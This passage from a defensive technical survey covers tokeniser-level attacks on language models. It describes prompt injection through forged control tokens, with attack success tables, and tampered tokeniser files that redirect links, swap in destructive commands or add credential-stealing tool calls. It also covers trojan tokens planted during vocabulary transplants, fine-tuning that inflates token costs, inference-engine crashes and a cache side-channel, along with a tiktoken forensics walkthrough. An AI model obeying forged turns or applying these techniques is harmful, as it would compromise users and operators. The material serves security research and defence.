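The ID matters much more if the system message includes a defence. Yang and colleagues repeated the test after adding a short warning telling the model that the user's message was data and to ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | No marker | Forged user turn, standard | Forged user turn, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
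| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

In Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain instructions but had almost no effect on a forged turn with real IDs. This makes sense because a forged turn appears to end the data the warning refers to. Removing the IDs halved the forged turn's success rate in Llama and cut it by three quarters in Ministral, but made little difference in Qwen and none in gpt-oss, which ignored the warning anyway.

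Zhan and colleagues found large effects in a more realistic setting. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result containing a hidden instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool that the attacker named. Each forged message came in two versions with exactly the same bytes, one with control IDs and one with ordinary tokens. The second version is longer, which might affect the model by itself, so they split some ordinary words in the first version to make the lengths equal. These are the success rates for instructions to take a harmful action:

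| Model | Control IDs | Same text, ordinary tokens | Roles named in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

When a second set of attacks that tried to steal data was included, the IDs made a difference of 39 to 66 points in every model except Qwen3-8B. The difference was smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete multi-step tasks, at 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Qwen3-32B.

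Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, but the control ID made a difference of only 0.3 points in Yang and colleagues' first test, against 58 here. With the warning in place, the difference was 48 points. The likely reason is that the first test gave the model little cause to resist, since the instruction was harmless and came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. An instruction in a tool result lacks that authority, so it gains much more from appearing to come from someone else. The larger figures are more relevant to an operator whose agent reads web pages.

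Deng and colleagues had earlier found that splitting the markers made no difference to Qwen3-8B, but they measured the probability of the attacker's tool call instead of counting successful attacks. When Zhan and colleagues repeated that measurement, the probability started above 99% in every case and barely changed, although the same splitting lowered the attack success rate by 54 points.

### Where a control token gets its authority

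Zhan and colleagues also replaced only the embeddings at the marker positions. In Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the normal embedding, 96.1% with the embedding of an unrelated control token, and 58.4% with the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker. The model therefore responds to something that the embeddings of control tokens share, and the exact ID isn't necessary.

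The model seems to learn this response during instruction tuning. In three pairs of models, the tuned version favoured the attacker's tool more strongly when the markers had their control IDs, while none of the base versions showed this preference. The researchers attribute this to control tokens appearing only at genuine boundaries at this stage, which makes their embeddings a reliable signal that a new speaker has begun.

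Without control-token IDs, a model can still work out from the text that a new turn seems to have started. Qwen3-8B does this in its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched that reasoning off, the success rate of forgeries made from ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while forgeries with control IDs worked slightly better.

This ability to infer a turn from text is a problem for hosted models, where the provider normally encodes a typed marker as ordinary characters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put forged user messages in the tool results that current closed models read in AgentDojo's office tasks. Claude Opus 5 carried out a malicious request 29.7% of the time when it came from the forged message and 28.6% when it came from the real user. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4 were 47.8% and 49.8%. Claude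 Opus 4.8 was the most resistant to forged messages relative to its real-user rate, at 22.0% and 34.8%. The test let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, but a real tool may remove or alter some of them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds rather than by its label. The evidence from closed models partly supports this, since typed text alone could pass as the user's. But style can't explain Zhan and colleagues' results, in which two versions of the same text had very different effects. Edelman and colleagues conclude that models use both style and structure, in proportions that vary by model.

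Preventing forged IDs is only a partial defence. Zhan and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to it can regain most of the success they lost.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

Some developers change the model so that it represents instructions and data differently. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a vector to every token to indicate its role. ASIDE also separates the two at the embedding layer. Yang and colleagues tested both on released models that share a base model and differ only in the separation method. Each cell shows the rate under standard and then nameless tokenisation:

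| Separation method | Accuracy without an attack | Attack with no marker | Forged user turn | Forged system turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 86.1% → 86.1% | 7.4% → 7.4% | 61.1% → 60.8% | 98.0% → 66.6% |
| ISE | 85.1% → 85.5% | 15.5% → 15.5% | 26.0% → 2.0% | 20.6% → 63.2% |
| ASIDE | 74.7% → 74.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly every attack, but the model also became 11.4 points less accurate at its normal work. Nameless tokenisation added nothing to ASIDE. With ISE, it nearly eliminated forged user turns but tripled the success of forged system turns, so Yang and colleagues' claim that it adds nothing to a model trained this way does not hold for ISE. An operator who combines nameless tokenisation with this kind of training should test the combination on the actual model.

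Training a model to resist one kind of attack can also leave it vulnerable to another. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist injected text that merely sounds like a user, but it remained vulnerable to text that imitates the structure of a turn. In a small artificial model, the same kind of training increased the model's reliance on structure.

They propose detecting the confusion instead. The application knows which parts of a conversation came from a tool, so it can compare that record with the role the model assigns to each passage. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, estimates that role. If the probe classifies part of a tool result as the user's text, the application flags it. The researchers trained the probe on conversations filled with random tokens, so it needed no examples of attacks, and it separated clean conversations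 from forged ones almost perfectly. The probe requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

### Control tokens that crash the server

A forged control token can also cause trouble before the model computes anything, because the inference engine, the software that runs the model, acts on some of these tokens itself. A model that accepts images, for example, has a placeholder token that marks where each picture belongs. At the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues showed in *Token Injection* that typed control tokens could crash several inference engines.

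GitHub's advisory *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) describes one of these flaws. vLLM counts the image or video placeholders among the token IDs and looks up the size of the image or video for each. If a placeholder came from typed text, there is no image or video, so vLLM reads from an empty list and stops with an error. In some installations the worker process exits and stays down until somebody restarts it. One server often handles requests from many customers, so a single message can interrupt service for all of them.

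The abstract for *Token Injection* (Black Hat, 2025) lists vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, MLX, Ollama and Hugging Face TGI as affected engines, along with six affected platforms, including Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and NVIDIA NIM. The researchers reported the problems in July and August 2025. According to the slides, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and vLLM had fixed them by the time of the talk. The SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face TGI and Ollama teams had not responded. The MLX team did not consider the problem a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as one that affects only the sender.

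The slides mark vLLM as "fixed", which seems to have been premature or to refer to only part of the problem. GitHub's advisory, published in May 2026 and crediting the same two speakers, lists every version from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as vulnerable. Its text describes the severity as high, but GitHub rates it moderate. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), the official record of the flaw, listed no known exploitation as of 13 May.

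vLLM had an earlier flaw of a similar kind. OSV's *CVE-2025-46560*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how versions 0.8.0 to 0.8.4 replaced each placeholder with a run of repeated tokens, using code whose running time grew with the square of the input length. Doubling the input made this step take about four times as long, so a long message full of placeholders could tie up the server.

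Ding and colleagues recommend removing control tokens from user input. They found that almost no open model has Hugging Face's built-in protection turned on, and that inference engines failed to start when the researchers enabled it. Nameless tokenisation should block the typed form of these attacks, since text could no longer produce a placeholder ID. It would not stop a caller who can send token IDs directly, so the engine also needs to check that every placeholder has a matching picture or clip.

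The researchers also built a program that sent many varied inputs to look for more serious flaws, such as a way to read or alter other users' conversations. It found none, but they had tested the servers only from the outside and think the question needs deeper study.

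## Altered tokeniser files and exposed tokeniser software

An attacker who can change a model's files can alter the model's replies as well as its input, without needing to forge control tokens.

### One edited string

A model download usually includes a tokeniser file alongside the weights, and the software loads it automatically. *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a post from NVIDIA's AI security team, points out that hundreds of derived models may share one tokeniser. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so an altered entry carries over to every model built on the altered copy.

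The tokeniser file determines which text each output ID becomes. Suppose a model with the toy vocabulary answers "Is the river high or low?" with ID 6, which decodes to "low". If somebody changes the string for ID 6 to "row", the model still predicts 6, but the user reads "row". Inspecting the model's weights would not reveal the change, because the edit doesn't alter them.

An edit can also change the model's input. In NVIDIA's example, the tokeniser for BERT, an older language model, encodes "deny" as 9772 and "allow" as 3499. If an attacker gives both words the ID 3499, the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users", while a log of the text still shows "deny". *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) had already described swapping two words' places in a tokeniser's dictionary, and making a tokeniser insert a negative token before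 a politician's name so that a classifier rates the sentence as negative.

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, May 2026), a HiddenLayer post, applied the idea to AI agents, using the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4. Each of its three demonstrations changed a single string. The first sent web addresses in the model's output through a server that an attacker could control. The second replaced a harmless command with a destructive one. The third added a tool call to every one the model made, and the added call could send the attacker any passwords and keys stored in the agent's environment.

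The damage occurs because an application acts on the decoded text. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, a post for the consultancy ControlPlane, recommends limiting which tools and secrets an agent can reach. The attack can leave visible signs, contrary to Holmes's claim that the victim sees none. In the second demonstration, the substituted command appeared in the model's report. In the third, hiding the extra call required a message from the attacker's server telling the model not to mention it.

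The attack works on models in three common formats. For SafeTensors and ONNX models, the attacker edits the separate tokeniser file that Hugging Face's library loads. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the vocabulary and the weights in one file, but an attacker can edit the vocabulary field without changing the weights.

### A token that activates after a transplant

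Developers sometimes combine models from different families, whose vocabularies differ. A tokeniser transplant gives the receiving model, called the base, an embedding for each token that only the other model, the donor, has. A common method approximates the token's donor embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of tokens that both models share, then reuses the weights in the base:

donor row ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

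new base row = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Here d₁ and b₁ are the first shared token's embeddings in the donor and the base, and w₁ is its weight.

The same weights can give very different results in the two models. Suppose two shared tokens have the rows (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.1) in the donor, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base. With weights of 1 and −1, the combined row is (0, 0.1) in the donor, which is close to zero, but (1, −1) in the base.

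In *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, later revised as *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues used this difference to plant a token that does nothing in the donor but appears constantly in the base. The donor almost never outputs the token because the token's row has little in common with the donor's usual hidden states. After the transplant, the row lines up with the base's average hidden state, which gives the token a high score in almost any context. The attacker chooses the token's string, which could be an insult, a hidden tag or nonsense that ruins the reply.

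Liu and colleagues tested 20 pairings of five small models on three sets of prompts. In 10 pairings, the token appeared in at least half of the base's replies to one of the sets, but in no more than 5% of the donor's replies to any set. They also paired one donor, Gemma-2-2B, with 13 bases, each of which needed its own planted row. The token's average rate of appearance was above 99% in eight of these bases, and its rate in the donor never exceeded 3%. They argue that an attacker could publish one donor with rows for many popular bases, but they report results for only one row at a time.

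Later fine-tuning suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the new training data. When the model continued encyclopaedia text, the token still appeared in more than 87% of outputs. Land and Bartolo's detector missed it in all 20 pairings, probably because the planted row resembles the rows of ordinary tokens.

Only people who transplant the altered vocabulary are at risk, and they can test the result. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing how often each token appears before and after the transplant, and giving the model nearly empty prompts to see whether a rare string becomes likely. This should easily find a token that turns up in most replies, but finding a tag that appears only occasionally would take many more samples.

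### More tokens for the same words

An attacker can also raise a company's costs without changing the tokeniser. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a contractor who is hired to fine-tune a company's model and trains it to write ordinary answers in non-canonical token sequences. In one example, the altered model wrote "She is as beautiful as a rainbow." in 19 tokens, where the tokeniser would use 8. Each output token takes another step of computation, so the sentence costs more to produce although it looks the same.

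The company that runs the model pays for the extra computation. If it charges per output token, its customers may pay too.

Wang and colleagues altered four models and tested them on three benchmarks. The second column of the table shows how many tokens the altered model generated for each token in the canonical version of the same text.

| Model | Token ratio | Average accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
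|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 81.9% → 80.4% | 84.5% → 78.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1.99 | 68.7% → 75.4% | 81.7% → 78.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.09 | 83.6% → 82.1% | 88.7% → 83.9% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 2.23 | 82.3% → 81.6% | 79.9% → 74.7% |

The researchers call the loss of accuracy minor. That is fair for the average scores, but every model lost between 3 and 6 points in mathematics, which a careful buyer might notice. OLMo-2's average rose because of a 20-point jump on a science quiz. A cruder version, which trained Llama to use the smallest possible pieces, raised the ratio to 4.11 but cut Llama's mathematics score to 58%.

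In a separate test on 50 everyday requests, the altered model took 2.44 times as long as the original to generate answers, although its visible answers were 10% shorter. Five existing defences, which look for odd prompts or repetitive output, flagged 18% of the altered model's exchanges and 22% of the original's. Two of them re-encoded the answer before examining it, which discards the evidence in the original tokens.

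The token ratio in the table compares the generated IDs with the canonical ones, a check that none of the five made. Unaltered models score 1.00, so a provider that saves the generated IDs should easily notice a ratio of 2. The alarm should depend on the ratio rather than on a single mismatch, because normal models occasionally produce mismatches too. A contractor could stay below a high threshold by training the model to fragment text less, but the attack would then cost the company less.

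### Reading a model's output from the processor's cache

Even unaltered tokeniser software can leak text. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program with no special privileges can reconstruct much of the output of a model running on the same computer.

The tokeniser decodes a token ID by looking it up in a table in memory, and the processor keeps recently used memory in a small, fast store called the cache. A second program can time its own memory accesses to find out which parts of the cache the look-up disturbed. It can distinguish only 64 parts, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about 2,000 tokens share each part. A single observation identified the right token less than 1% of the time.

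A sequence of observations reveals much more, because looking up the same token leaves a similar trace each time while the process runs, and language is predictable. The researchers first sent the model their own requests to learn which traces went with which tokens. They then trained another language model to turn sequences of traces into text.

GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. It accepted 57 to 87% of complete replies in general conversation, 60 to 93% in medical conversation and 49 to 96% for code, depending on the model, software and hardware. These rates are generous, because the judge accepted some poor matches, such as a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi for one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. No more than 58% of complete replies in general conversation had a similarity score of at least 0.9, where 1 is the maximum.

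These tests also matched recorded traces to existing texts. On a live agent, OpenClaw, the researchers reconstructed 30% of reply openings, compared with 62% in the equivalent controlled test. On a newer Intel processor, they reconstructed 38% of openings with Phi-3-mini and 32% with Llama 3. An observer could therefore often learn what a private conversation was about. A random password would be much harder to recover, because its characters don't follow the patterns of ordinary language.

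The attack matters mostly to people who run models on their own or shared machines. The observer's program has to run on the same processor core as the tokeniser, which is possible when simultaneous multithreading lets two programs share a core. Turning this feature off blocks the attack, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25 to 35%.

They also suggest shuffling the look-up table or restarting the process regularly. Either makes the learned traces useless for later output, but an attacker can learn the new ones, and collecting enough observations took as little as six minutes. Dividing the cache between programs would also help, but few consumer systems support it. Requiring a password for requests to the local model should make the learning stage harder, though the researchers don't suggest this.

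### Checking the files

The most direct defence against an edited file is to check that it matches the publisher's release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this check. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the package, including the weights, configuration and tokeniser, and signs the list. If someone edits one vocabulary string, the file's hash no longer matches and verification fails. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, and Holmes describes a tool that stops a server cluster from starting a model that fails the check.

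Malware scanning is no substitute for checking tokeniser files for tampering. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, leaked secrets and unsafe pickle files (a Python format that can run code when software loads it), according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), but an edited vocabulary is still an ordinary text file. Holmes reports that in May 2026 HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner for this kind of tampering.

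A valid signature proves who signed the package and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't protect against a signer who planted a token or trained the model to fragment its output. It also can't protect a file that an attacker edits after the check, so NVIDIA recommends verifying the tokeniser when the software loads it as well as at download.

Converted models are another gap, because the publisher's signature covers only the original files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 popular GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild its files exactly. They worked out the missing settings for four repositories that disclosed more than most and reproduced seven of eight files, so better records would solve much of the problem.

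Even without such records, a user can compare a converted model's vocabulary with the publisher's, entry by entry, since there is little reason to change the strings during conversion. The comparison should include the merges and control tokens. It will find any changed string but not FragToken, which leaves the vocabulary intact. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a planted token in a reserved slot instead of adding an entry. The comparison would reveal the change if the slot had been renamed. Otherwise, only a check of the weights would.

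A user with no trusted copy can still run encode-decode tests, which find some edits. The table shows two ways of altering the toy vocabulary, using the merging loop from the first section:

| Vocabulary | ID 6 decodes to | That text encodes to | "low" encodes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | low | [6] | [6] |
| ID 6 changed to "row" | row | [4, 1, 2] | [5, 2] |
| Strings of IDs 6 and 7 swapped | er | [6] | [7] |

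In the second row, decoding ID 6 and encoding the result gives different IDs, so the test exposes the edit. A test that started from the text would miss it, because "low" encodes to [5, 2], which decodes to "low" again. The swap in the third row passes the test in both directions, although the model receives the ID it learned as "er" whenever someone types "low". The test also flags some unaltered files, because some genuine vocabularies contain unreachable tokens. Some production tokenisers look for a whole chunk in the vocabulary before they try any merges, so they would encode "row" as [6] and the altered file would pass.

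An investigator can use saved token IDs to check for tampering afterwards. For output, the investigator decodes the model's IDs with a clean copy of the tokeniser and compares the result with the text the application received. For input, the investigator encodes the user's text with the clean copy and compares the IDs with those the model received. These comparisons would expose both the swap and the single edited string if the affected tokens appeared in the saved conversation.

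## Reading a suspicious input with tiktoken

To compare a message with the tokens a model received, an analyst has to repeat the tokeniser's work and read the result one token at a time. With OpenAI's tiktoken library, this takes about twenty lines of Python. The analyst saves the message's bytes, lists its code points, picks the encoding that the target model uses, encodes the text, prints each token ID beside its bytes, and compares the result with a cleaned copy. (In tiktoken, an "encoding" is a named vocabulary together with its splitting pattern and control tokens.)

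### Saving the bytes

Copying a message out of a chat window or an e-mail can change it before the inspection starts, and even a difference in trailing white space can change the tokens. OpenAI's tests for tiktoken show this in version 0.12.0, which the Linux distribution openSUSE hosts as *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*. In one test, the word "today" followed by a line break and a space encodes to 31213, 198, 220 under cl100k_base. With one more line break at the end, the IDs are 31213, 27907. If an editor trimmed trailing spaces, the analyst would therefore see different tokens from the ones the model received.

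It is safest to start with the original file or request body. The script should open a file in binary mode, because Python's text mode converts Windows line endings.

```python
import unicodedata

raw = open("message.bin", "rb").read()
text = raw.decode("utf-8")

for i, ch in enumerate(text):
    name = unicodedata.name(ch, "no name")
    print(i, f"U+{ord(ch):04X}", name, unicodedata.category(ch))
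```

The decode call stops with an error if the bytes aren't valid UTF-8, and that error is worth recording. The loop then prints each character's position, code point, official name and category. Zero-width characters and tag characters have the category Cf ("format"). Variation selectors are in Mn, the same category as combining accents, so the name identifies them more reliably than the category.

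### Choosing the encoding

The function `get_encoding` takes an encoding's name, such as "o200k_base". On first use it downloads the vocabulary file from OpenAI and keeps a copy, so a machine without internet access needs the file in advance. The function `encoding_for_model` takes a model's name and looks it up first in a list of exact names, then in a list of prefixes.

tiktoken's look-up from model name to encoding has gaps. In version 0.12.0, "gpt-5" and any name starting with "gpt-5-" map to o200k_base, but "gpt-5.6" matches neither entry and raises a KeyError. An older file, Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py*, has no entry for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. An error is fairly harmless, because the analyst then has to choose an encoding by hand.

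A wrong match is worse because it produces no warning. Version 0.12.0 correctly maps "gpt-4.1" to o200k_base, but the name of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 starts with "ft:gpt-4.1", which has no entry of its own and matches the shorter prefix "ft:gpt-4". The function therefore returns cl100k_base, and every later step runs normally on the wrong vocabulary.

Most of OpenAI's recent models use the o200k_base encoding. The docs.rs documentation for *tiktoken 3.7.1*, an independent Rust library, lists this encoding for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, the o1, o3 and o4-mini models, and GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, and lists o200k_harmony for gpt-oss. The docs.rs documentation for *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, a different Rust library, lists the same encodings for the GPT-5 series and gpt-oss.

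It is less certain which encoding GPT-6 uses. Version 0.14.0 of tiktoken was released on 17 August 2026 (*tiktoken 0.14.0*, Jain, 2026), before GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September (*GPT 6*). OpenAI has kept o200k_base since GPT-4o, so it is a reasonable first guess, but an analyst should test it. The analyst can send the model several short texts whose token counts differ between the candidate encodings, then check the input token counts that the API reports. Because the chat template adds a fixed number of tokens, the analyst should compare the differences between the texts' counts. A mismatch rules out an encoding, and a match on varied texts makes it likely.

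### Printing each token

The next part of the script encodes the text and prints one line per token:

```python
import tiktoken

enc = tiktoken.get_encoding("o200k_base")
ids = enc.encode(text, disallowed_special=())
_, offsets = enc.decode_with_offsets(ids)

for start, token in zip(offsets, ids):
    piece = enc.decode_single_token_bytes(token)
    print(start, token, piece.hex(" "))
```

`decode_single_token_bytes` returns the exact bytes for one token ID. `decode_with_offsets` returns the text and the position where each token starts, counted in characters from zero. For "hello world" the positions are 0 and 5, because the second token includes the space.

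If two tokens have the same position, they encode parts of the same character. OpenAI's tests include a Chinese sentence of 14 characters that takes 17 tokens under cl100k_base. Positions 3, 4 and 8 each appear twice because the characters there, 渴, 望 and 智, are each split across two tokens. A repeated position is therefore not evidence of tampering in Chinese text, though it is worth checking in an English invoice.

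Tokens that hold a single byte are recognisable from their IDs. GPT-2's vocabulary gives its first 256 IDs to the 256 possible bytes, in an unusual order that the library's loading code spells out:

| IDs | Bytes (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|
| 0–93 | 21–7E (visible ASCII characters) |
| 94–105 | A1–AC |
| 106–187 | AE–FF |
| 188–220 | 00–20 (220 is the space) |
| 221 | 7F |
| 222–254 | 80–A0 |
| 255 | AD |

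The IDs in the tests for cl100k_base fit the same order. One test encodes a space, the invisible control character U+0085 and a zero, and the expected IDs are 220, 126, 227 and 15. UTF-8 stores U+0085 as the bytes C2 and 85. In the table, AE is 106 and C2 comes 20 places later, so C2 is 126. Similarly, 80 is 222 and 85 comes five places later, so 85 is 227. An ID from 94 to 187 or from 222 to 255 is therefore always part of a non-ASCII character.

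These numbers differ in other vocabularies, so looking up an ID in the wrong one can mislead an analyst. DeepSeek's tokeniser uses 178 for the byte F3, while GPT-2's uses 175. An analyst who found 178 in a DeepSeek log and looked it up in GPT-2's vocabulary would get F6, a byte that valid UTF-8 never contains. They would report corrupted input, although the real byte was F3, the normal first byte of a tag character.

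The error can also occur when encoding text. For example, someone who checked a GPT-4o prompt with r50k_base would see お split into two tokens, although the model received it as one.

### What plain decoding hides

The replacement character �, which `decode` prints for invalid bytes, can come from at least three different inputs: a stray byte that belongs to no character, the first part of a character whose remaining bytes are missing, or a real � (U+FFFD) in the original text.

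The thumbs-up emoji, for example, has the UTF-8 bytes F0 9F 91 8D and the cl100k_base IDs 9468, 239, 235. The last two IDs stand for the single bytes 91 and 8D, so 9468 must stand for F0 9F. Decoding all three IDs together gives the emoji, but decoding them one at a time gives three replacement characters, although nothing is wrong with the input. If a caller had sent only the first two IDs, plain decoding would give a single �, and nobody could tell from a log of the text which bytes the model had received.

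`decode_single_token_bytes` avoids this, as does `decode_bytes`, which returns the bytes of a whole list of token IDs. Setting `errors="strict"` makes `decode` raise an error instead. `decode_with_offsets` is always strict, so it fails on saved IDs that don't form valid text. For those, the loop should print the bytes without positions.

Encoding can add a replacement character too. JSON, the format of most API requests, can represent an emoji as two escape codes called surrogates. tiktoken joins a complete pair into the right character, but it replaces a lone surrogate with � and encodes that. A script that reads text from JSON should therefore check for lone surrogates before encoding it.

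### Names of control tokens

Two settings of `encode` determine what happens when the text contains a control token's name. `disallowed_special` lists the names that make the function stop with a ValueError. `allowed_special` lists the names that it converts to their reserved IDs. By default the first list contains every name and the second is empty. openSUSE's copy documents the results for the end-of-text marker in GPT-2's vocabulary:

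| Settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | ValueError |
| `disallowed_special=()` | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 |
| `allowed_special="all"` | 50256 |

Emptying the list of disallowed names, as in the middle row, stops tiktoken from raising an error but does not let control tokens in. The name is encoded as seven ordinary tokens. `encode_ordinary` does the same thing slightly faster.

An analyst should run the second and third settings and compare them. The second gives the tokens that a careful service would send to the model. The third gives the tokens that a careless service might send, and any reserved ID in it marks a possible forgery:

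```python
reserved = {enc.encode_single_token(s) for s in enc.special_tokens_set}
careless = enc.encode(text, allowed_special="all")
print([token for token in careless if token in reserved])
```

The library's `is_special_token` function should make the set in the first line unnecessary, but it can't work in version 0.12.0 because it reads a value that the class never assigns.

An empty result doesn't prove that the text contains no control-token names, because each encoding checks only its own list. *tiktoken 3.5.1* on docs.rs reports 199,998 regular tokens and two special ones in o200k_base. o200k_harmony has the same regular tokens and splitting pattern but reserves 1,090 IDs, including those for the markers that open and close a message. Checking a gpt-oss prompt with o200k_base therefore gives the right ID for every ordinary token but raises no error for a forged message marker. Similarly,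 cl100k_base lacks the two chat-turn markers that OpenAI adds as IDs 100264 and 100265 in its example of extending the library.

Control-token names aren't the only cause of a ValueError. One test checks for the same error when o200k_base encodes a million copies of the letter x, which is too much for its splitting pattern. In May 2024 the developer simonw asked for a separate error type for control tokens, in a request listed under OpenAI's *Issues*. Version 0.12.0 still used the general one, though the error message includes the control token's name. `encode_ordinary` crashes when the splitting pattern fails, so `encode` with the control-token check turned off is the better choice for inspecting hostile text.

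Older versions had a more serious fault. In Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py*, the function `encode_to_numpy`, which returns the IDs as a numerical array, passes the full list of control tokens to the encoder regardless of the caller's settings. If the check for control tokens was off, a control token's name typed into the input became its reserved ID, even when the settings should have made it ordinary text. OpenAI's changelog records a fix in version 0.11.0. Anyone investigating an old incident should therefore find out which version the service was running and which function it called.

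Software that wraps tiktoken can also affect the tokens. A wrapper in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, always encodes control-token names as plain text. It also splits long texts and long repetitions before encoding them. Merges can't cross those splits, so encoding the whole text in one call to tiktoken may give different tokens near each split.

### An invoice line from start to finish

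Suppose an accounts department receives an invoice with the line "Tax due 40 [END]". The a in "Tax" is Cyrillic, a zero-width space precedes the e in "due", and "[END]" is the name of a control token in the model's vocabulary.

A small vocabulary makes every step possible to check by hand. tiktoken lets a user define one, and this one gives each byte its own value as an ID, then adds seven longer tokens and one control token:

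```python
ranks = {bytes([i]): i for i in range(256)}
for piece in (b"Ta", b"Tax", b" d", b" du", b" due", b" 4", b" 40"):
    ranks[piece] = len(ranks)

enc = tiktoken.Encoding(
    name="toy_invoice",
    pat_str=r" ?\p{L}+| ?\p{N}+| ?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+|\s+",
    mergeable_ranks=ranks,
    special_tokens={"[END]": 263},
)
text = "T\u0430x du\u200be 40 [END]"
```

The new tokens get the IDs 256 to 262 in the order listed, so "Tax" is 257, " due" is 260 and " 40" is 262. The splitting pattern is a simplified form of GPT-2's.

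The list of code points already shows two of the three oddities. Position 1 is U+0430, CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER A, and position 6 is U+200B, ZERO WIDTH SPACE. The line has 17 code points, one more than a reader can see.

Their bytes follow from UTF-8. A two-byte character has the form 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, where the x's are the code point's binary digits. U+0430 is 10000110000 in binary, so it is encoded as 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0. A three-byte character has the form 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx, so U+200B is encoded as 11100010 10000000 10001011, or E2 80 8B. The whole line takes 20 bytes, and the same line typed normally takes 16.

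With the alarm turned off, the script prints 16 tokens. These are the first ten:

| Position | ID | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 54 | T |
| 1 | 208 | D0 | first byte of Cyrillic а |
| 1 | 176 | B0 | second byte of Cyrillic а |
| 2 | 120 | 78 | x |
| 3 | 259 | 20 64 75 | space, d, u |
| 6 | 226 | E2 | first byte of the zero-width space |
| 6 | 128 | 80 | second byte |
| 6 | 139 | 8B | third byte |
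| 7 | 101 | 65 | e |
| 8 | 262 | 20 34 30 | space, 4, 0 |

The other six are 32, 91, 69, 78, 68 and 93, which stand for a space, an opening bracket, the three letters of "END" and a closing bracket.

The next step is to compare the line with its normalised form:

```python
for form in ("NFC", "NFKC"):
    print(form, unicodedata.normalize(form, text) == text)
```

Both comparisons print True because normalisation does not change lookalike letters or zero-width characters. The analyst therefore has to retype the visible text and encode that. The retyped line gives nine tokens, with IDs 257, 260 and 262 followed by the same last six IDs as before. "Tax" has gone from four tokens to one and " due" from five to one, which shows where both changes are.

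The last check is the control token. With its default settings, `encode` raises a ValueError that identifies "[END]". With `allowed_special="all"`, the line ends in 32, 263 instead of 32, 91, 69, 78, 68, 93. Whether the model receives 263 depends on the service, so the analyst should compare both sequences with the token IDs in the service's log, if the service records them.

A production vocabulary would give different IDs and could group the bytes differently. In the cl100k_base and o200k_base patterns, a chunk of letters can begin with one character that is neither a letter nor a digit, so the zero-width space and the e after it would fall in the same chunk. GPT-2's pattern separates them, as the toy pattern does. A large vocabulary may also have a single token for a common invisible character, so searching the printed bytes for E2 80 8B is safer than looking for a run of single-byte tokens.

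### Recognising the oddities

The same few signs turn up in real inspections:

| Sign in the output | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Several single-byte tokens at one position | a rare or invisible character |
| The same group of byte tokens again and again | a run of tag characters or variation selectors |
| A familiar word in several pieces | a lookalike letter, or a hidden character inside it |
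| A reserved ID, usually near the top of the vocabulary | a control token, possibly forged |
| An ID on a list of known glitch tokens | a string the model may misread |

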